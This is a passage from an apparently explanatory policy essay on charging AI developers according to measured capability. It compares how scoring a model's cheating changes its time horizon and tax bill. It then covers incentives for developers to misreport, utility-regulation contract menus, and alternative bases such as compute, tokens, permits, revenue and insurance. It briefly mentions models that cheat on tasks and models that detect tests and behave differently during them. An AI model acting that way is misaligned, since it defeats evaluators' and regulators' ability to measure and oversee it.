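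It is also unclear who should pay. Suppose one company's model has a time horizon of 10 hours, and another company raises it to 15 by adding tools and further training. A regulator could reasonably charge the second company for the extra five hours, but only if someone tested the model before and after the changes. Faivre and Cen warn that companies could relabel their systems or split themselves into several firms to escape definitions of who must pay. They suggest relying partly on how a company markets its products, which would make it hard for a company that advertises an AI agent to claim for tax purposes that it only sells software.

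### One model with three tax bills

Suppose a government charged $10 million for every hour of a model's time horizon. GPT-5.6 Sol would owe very different amounts depending on how the tester counted attempts in which the model cheated. The last column applies another invented rate, $50 million for each time the horizon doubles beyond one hour:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | Charge at $10 million per hour | Charge at $50 million per doubling |
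|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | $113 million | $175 million |
| Discarded | 71 hours | $710 million | $307 million |
| Counts as success | more than 270 hours | more than $2.7 billion | more than $404 million |

Under the hourly rate, the highest charge is at least 24 times the lowest for the same model and test runs. A law that set one scoring rule would settle which row applies, but METR's margin of error for the first row alone would allow a charge anywhere from $50 million to $400 million.

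The scoring rule would also change how developers train their models. If cheating counts as failure, a model that frequently cheats gets a shorter horizon and a smaller bill, so a developer would pay more after training its model to behave honestly. If cheating counts as success, the developer has a reason to prevent it, but the estimate is then far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

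Charging for each doubling reduces the ratio between the highest and lowest bills to a little over two to one. Measurement errors then affect the bill less, but large increases in capability also cost less. A developer would pay $50 million to go from 100 hours to 200, the same as to go from one hour to two. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the real harm.

METR's horizon also comes from software tasks, so a charge based on it would fall on useful programming too. Most people who want a model to work on software for 71 hours don't intend to use it for attacks. A horizon based on hacking tasks would be closer to the harm, but UK AISI's tasks are already too easy to measure recent models that run without a token limit.

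### Why a higher rate makes lying more attractive

A higher tax rate increases the reward for a false filing, though a regulator might want one so that developers take the risk seriously. Suppose the law told developers to discard attempts in which the model cheated, and a developer whose correct figure was 71 hours filed 11.3. At $10 million per hour, it would save $597 million in tax. If the fine for a false filing were $1.2 billion, the chance of detection would have to be about 50% to make lying unprofitable. At $20 million per hour, it would have to be more than 99%. If the rate were much higher than that, the developer would gain from lying even if it were certain to be caught, unless it also had to pay the tax it had avoided.

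The fine therefore has to rise with the rate. It could be a multiple of the unpaid charge, as in many tax systems. If the developer had to pay the unpaid charge plus a fine of twice that amount, a one-in-three chance of detection would be enough, whatever the rate.

A threshold would create a different incentive, to score just below it. Suppose developers paid nothing for models below 10 hours but paid for every hour for models above it. A developer would owe $113 million for a model measured at 11.3 hours and nothing for one measured at 9.9. A slightly smaller token budget could lower the result from 11.3 to 9.9, and the margin of error is so wide that officials would struggle to prove the lower figure wrong. They should expect many results just below 10 hours, just as Gujarat's auditors reported many pollution readings just below the legal limit.

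Charging only for the hours above 10 would help, because the developer at 11.3 hours would then owe $13 million. The German banks' estimates suggest the rate should also rise gradually throughout.

### How utility regulators get companies to reveal their costs

Electricity and water companies have long been able to gain by overstating their costs to regulators. In 1982 the economists David Baron and Roger Myerson worked out what a regulator should do if it can't observe a company's costs at all.

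Suppose a company's cost is either £10 or £14 per unit, and only the company knows which. If the regulator covers whatever cost the company reports, a £10 company will report £14 and keep £4 per unit. To get an honest report, the regulator has to let the £10 company earn as much by reporting £10 as it could by reporting £14. If a company that reports £14 may sell 100 units, that profit is £400. If it may sell only 50, the profit falls to £200, but customers of a company whose cost really is £14 get less than they need. The regulator has to choose between leaving more profit with efficient companies and restricting inefficient ones.

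Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole extended the idea in 1986 to regulators that can see what a company spends but not how hard it tried to save money. In their solution, the regulator offers a menu of contracts. An efficient company chooses one that lets it keep most of its savings, and a company with unavoidably high costs chooses one that covers more of its spending.

Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, used a menu of this kind in its 2004 review of electricity network charges. Consultants estimated how much each company needed to invest, and Ofgem set that estimate at 100. Each company then gave its own forecast, which determined its allowance, its share of any saving or overspending, and a fixed bonus or deduction. Here are three of the options:

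| Company's forecast | Allowance | Company's share of savings or overspending | Bonus or deduction | Result if it spends 100 | Result if it spends 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 105 | 40% | +2.5 | +4.5 | −3.5 |
| 120 | 110 | 30% | +0.6 | +3.6 | −2.4 |
| 140 | 115 | 20% | −2.4 | +0.6 | −3.4 |

A company does best by forecasting what it expects to spend, whether that is 100 or 120. Customers pay extra for this honesty, because the company that spends 100 receives 104.5.

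A regulator could offer AI developers a similar choice. Suppose each developer picks one of two plans before release, and a year later the regulator itself measures the model's time horizon on a stored copy. Plan A costs $50 million plus $15 million per hour of measured time horizon, and Plan B costs $150 million plus $5 million per hour. A developer that expects a result of 5 hours would pay $125 million under Plan A and $175 million under Plan B. One that expects 30 hours would pay $500 million under Plan A and $300 million under Plan B. The plans cost the same at 10 hours, so a developer that chooses Plan B reveals that it expects a longer time horizon than that, and the regulator can test its model first.

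The regulator gives up $200 million on the 30-hour model to learn this. It also charges the developer of the more capable model less for each additional hour, which weakens the incentive to limit capability. That may be worthwhile if the main purpose is early warning, but it is awkward for a charge meant to discourage danger.

The bigger difficulty is the measurement a year later. Ofgem's menu works because a company's spending eventually appears in its accounts. An AI regulator would need a retest that the developer couldn't influence, and a model that can detect tests might behave differently during them, which would mislead both the developer and the regulator. The regulator couldn't rely on actual damage instead of a retest, because a dangerous model may by luck cause no harm for years.

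A network company also knows its own costs fairly well, whereas an AI developer may not know what its model can do, and no contract can make it reveal what it doesn't know. Guerreiro and colleagues make the same distinction when they argue that AI regulation has to produce new information as well as draw out what companies already know.

In 2004, Britain had 14 electricity distribution areas with similar, slowly changing equipment, and Ofgem set charges for five years at a time. There are fewer frontier developers, and they replace their models within months. They can also delay a release or move some of their work abroad, while an electricity network has to keep supplying the same area. A menu that took too much from developers might drive away the companies the regulator wanted to learn about.

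### Would something else be easier to charge for?

A government could avoid many of these problems by charging for something simpler. The simpler bases are easier to check but say less about danger:

| Basis of the charge | How well officials can verify it | How closely it follows risk | Does it cover internal models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured capability | Poorly without transcripts and retests | Closely, if the tests are good | Yes, if the law requires tests |
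| Computing power | Fairly well | Loosely | Yes |
| Tokens sold | Only in part | Poorly | No |
| Tradable computing permits | Fairly well, until test results affect the number required | Loosely, or more closely with risk weights | Yes, if they cover training |
| Revenue | Well | Poorly | Only through the company's other sales |
| Insurance premiums | The insurer has to check | Closely up to the policy limit, if the insurer can estimate the risk | Yes, if the policy includes them |

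**Computing power.** Officials can check a company's declared computing use against its chip purchases, electricity bills and cloud contracts. A tax on training also covers models the company never releases. In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, the blogger thezvi argues that a tax on each use would push developers towards fewer and more powerful models. The post favours taxing large training runs instead, at a rate that rises faster than their size.

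An older proposal by Sammet and Wale on the Effective Altruism Forum would base the charge on a model's number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it) multiplied by the amount of training data. They prefer a proportional rate to a steeply rising one. If a developer built an equally dangerous model with half the parameters, a proportional charge of $1 trillion would fall to $500 billion and still be prohibitive, while a steeply rising charge might almost disappear. A proportional rate also prevents developers from saving money by splitting the training data into several batches.

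Under both versions, greater efficiency would lower a company's bill without making its models less dangerous. A reader commenting on Sammet and Wale also objects that the first company to reach a new level of capability creates most of the risk, but later companies with similar models would pay just as much. This objection is convincing for the risk of a race towards ever more powerful AI, but less so for crime, because each additional model with weak safeguards gives criminals another option.

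Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a percentage tax on the tokens that AI companies sell to final customers. At 10%, a company would owe 10 cents for every dollar it billed. The tax is meant to replace the revenue that governments lose if AI takes over people's jobs. Taxing tokens has an advantage for that purpose, because each country can tax its own users even if the model runs abroad. A company would also owe the same tax on 1,000 tokens if a more efficient model produced them with half the computation.

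They rate the tax as highly auditable, but the problems they describe cast doubt on that rating. A developer can divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, secretly use a cheaper model, or misstate the number of hidden reasoning tokens. They suggest that cloud companies check the token count first, that officials fall back on an average rate for each type of model, and that auditors get access to the model's workings as a last resort. They concede that the first two steps don't work yet. Companies that run open models on their own computers would escape all three steps unless governments tracked their chips.

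Token counts are a poor measure of danger. Under a per-token charge, a million tokens of homework help would cost as much as a million tokens of attack code, and a developer would owe nothing for a model it used only internally.

Under a tradable permit system, the regulator sets the total amount of computing power, and companies buy and sell the right to use it. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* comes closest to proposing a capability charge. Christoph would require permits for high-stakes training runs and adjust the number of permits according to independent evaluations of the developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse.

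Suppose a run needs 100 permits at $1 million each. A developer with strong safeguards might have a multiplier of 0.8 and pay $80 million, while one with weak safeguards might have a multiplier of 1.5 and pay $150 million. The evaluation affects only the multiplier, so if multipliers had to stay between 0.8 and 1.5, even a completely false evaluation would change the bill by less than a factor of two. Bank regulators use minimum values for the same reason.

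Christoph admits that "compute is not harm", and that companies might split up their training runs to stay below the threshold. He points out that Europe's carbon market also began badly, with too many permits and a collapse in prices, before the emissions it covers fell by about 47%. But thousands of factories and power stations trade carbon permits, while only a handful of companies would trade compute permits. One of them could buy extra permits to keep a rival from training. The most confident developer would also tend to outbid the others, so trading could bring back the problem that Guerreiro and colleagues wanted to solve with fixed limits.

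*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes saving energy and helping smaller companies by requiring permits to run models, but not to train them. In its mathematical model, if doubling the computation halves a model's error and a permit costs as much as the computation, a company uses about 29% less computation. The scheme may be good for the climate, but it doesn't cover the training runs that create new abilities. Each company would also get more free permits the more computation it had recently used, so the total wouldn't be a firm limit.

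**Revenue.** Revenue is the easiest of these to check because accounts are audited, and companies already report it to tax authorities. Faivre and Cen think a tax on unusually high profits could make the largest developers contribute to the cost of widespread risks that nobody can trace to a single model. They acknowledge that the tax wouldn't distinguish harmful uses from helpful ones. A developer could also train a far more dangerous model for internal use and owe nothing extra until the model made money.

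Revenue is a better base for a fee that funds supervision than for a charge meant to change behaviour. A fee of 0.1% on a developer with $20 billion in revenue would raise $20 million, twice the maximum Congress set aside for CAISI in the 2026 budget. Jayapal's framework would fund its regulator from charter fees, and New York will similarly bill developers for its new office. A 0.1% fee would be too low to affect what a developer builds, but it could pay for the tests that a more ambitious charge would require.

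If a law made developers liable for damage and required them to carry insurance, insurers would set the price. An insurer that underestimates the risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to read the transcripts carefully. If the developer hid a test result, the insurer can refuse to pay or demand its money back. A developer might therefore tell its insurer things it would rather keep from a tax authority.

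Insurers usually set prices from past claims, but they have almost none for AI disasters. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The fair premium is $100 million a year. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, it would be $10 million. Even a hundred years without a disaster would barely help an insurer tell the two apart, since that would happen about 90% of the time in the first case and 99% in the second. The insurer would have to rely on the same capability tests as a regulator.

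Insurers also limit what they will cover. If a policy paid only the first $1 billion, the premium for a 1 in 1,000 risk would be about $1 million a year, or 1% of the expected harm. Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from ordinary corporate policies. The United States had a similar problem with nuclear power and partly solved it with the Price-Anderson Act. Each plant buys about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident exceeds that, all the operators share the further cost up to a legal limit. AI developers that shared losses this way would have a strong reason to check each other's safety tests, but they would also have to show their own tests to competitors.
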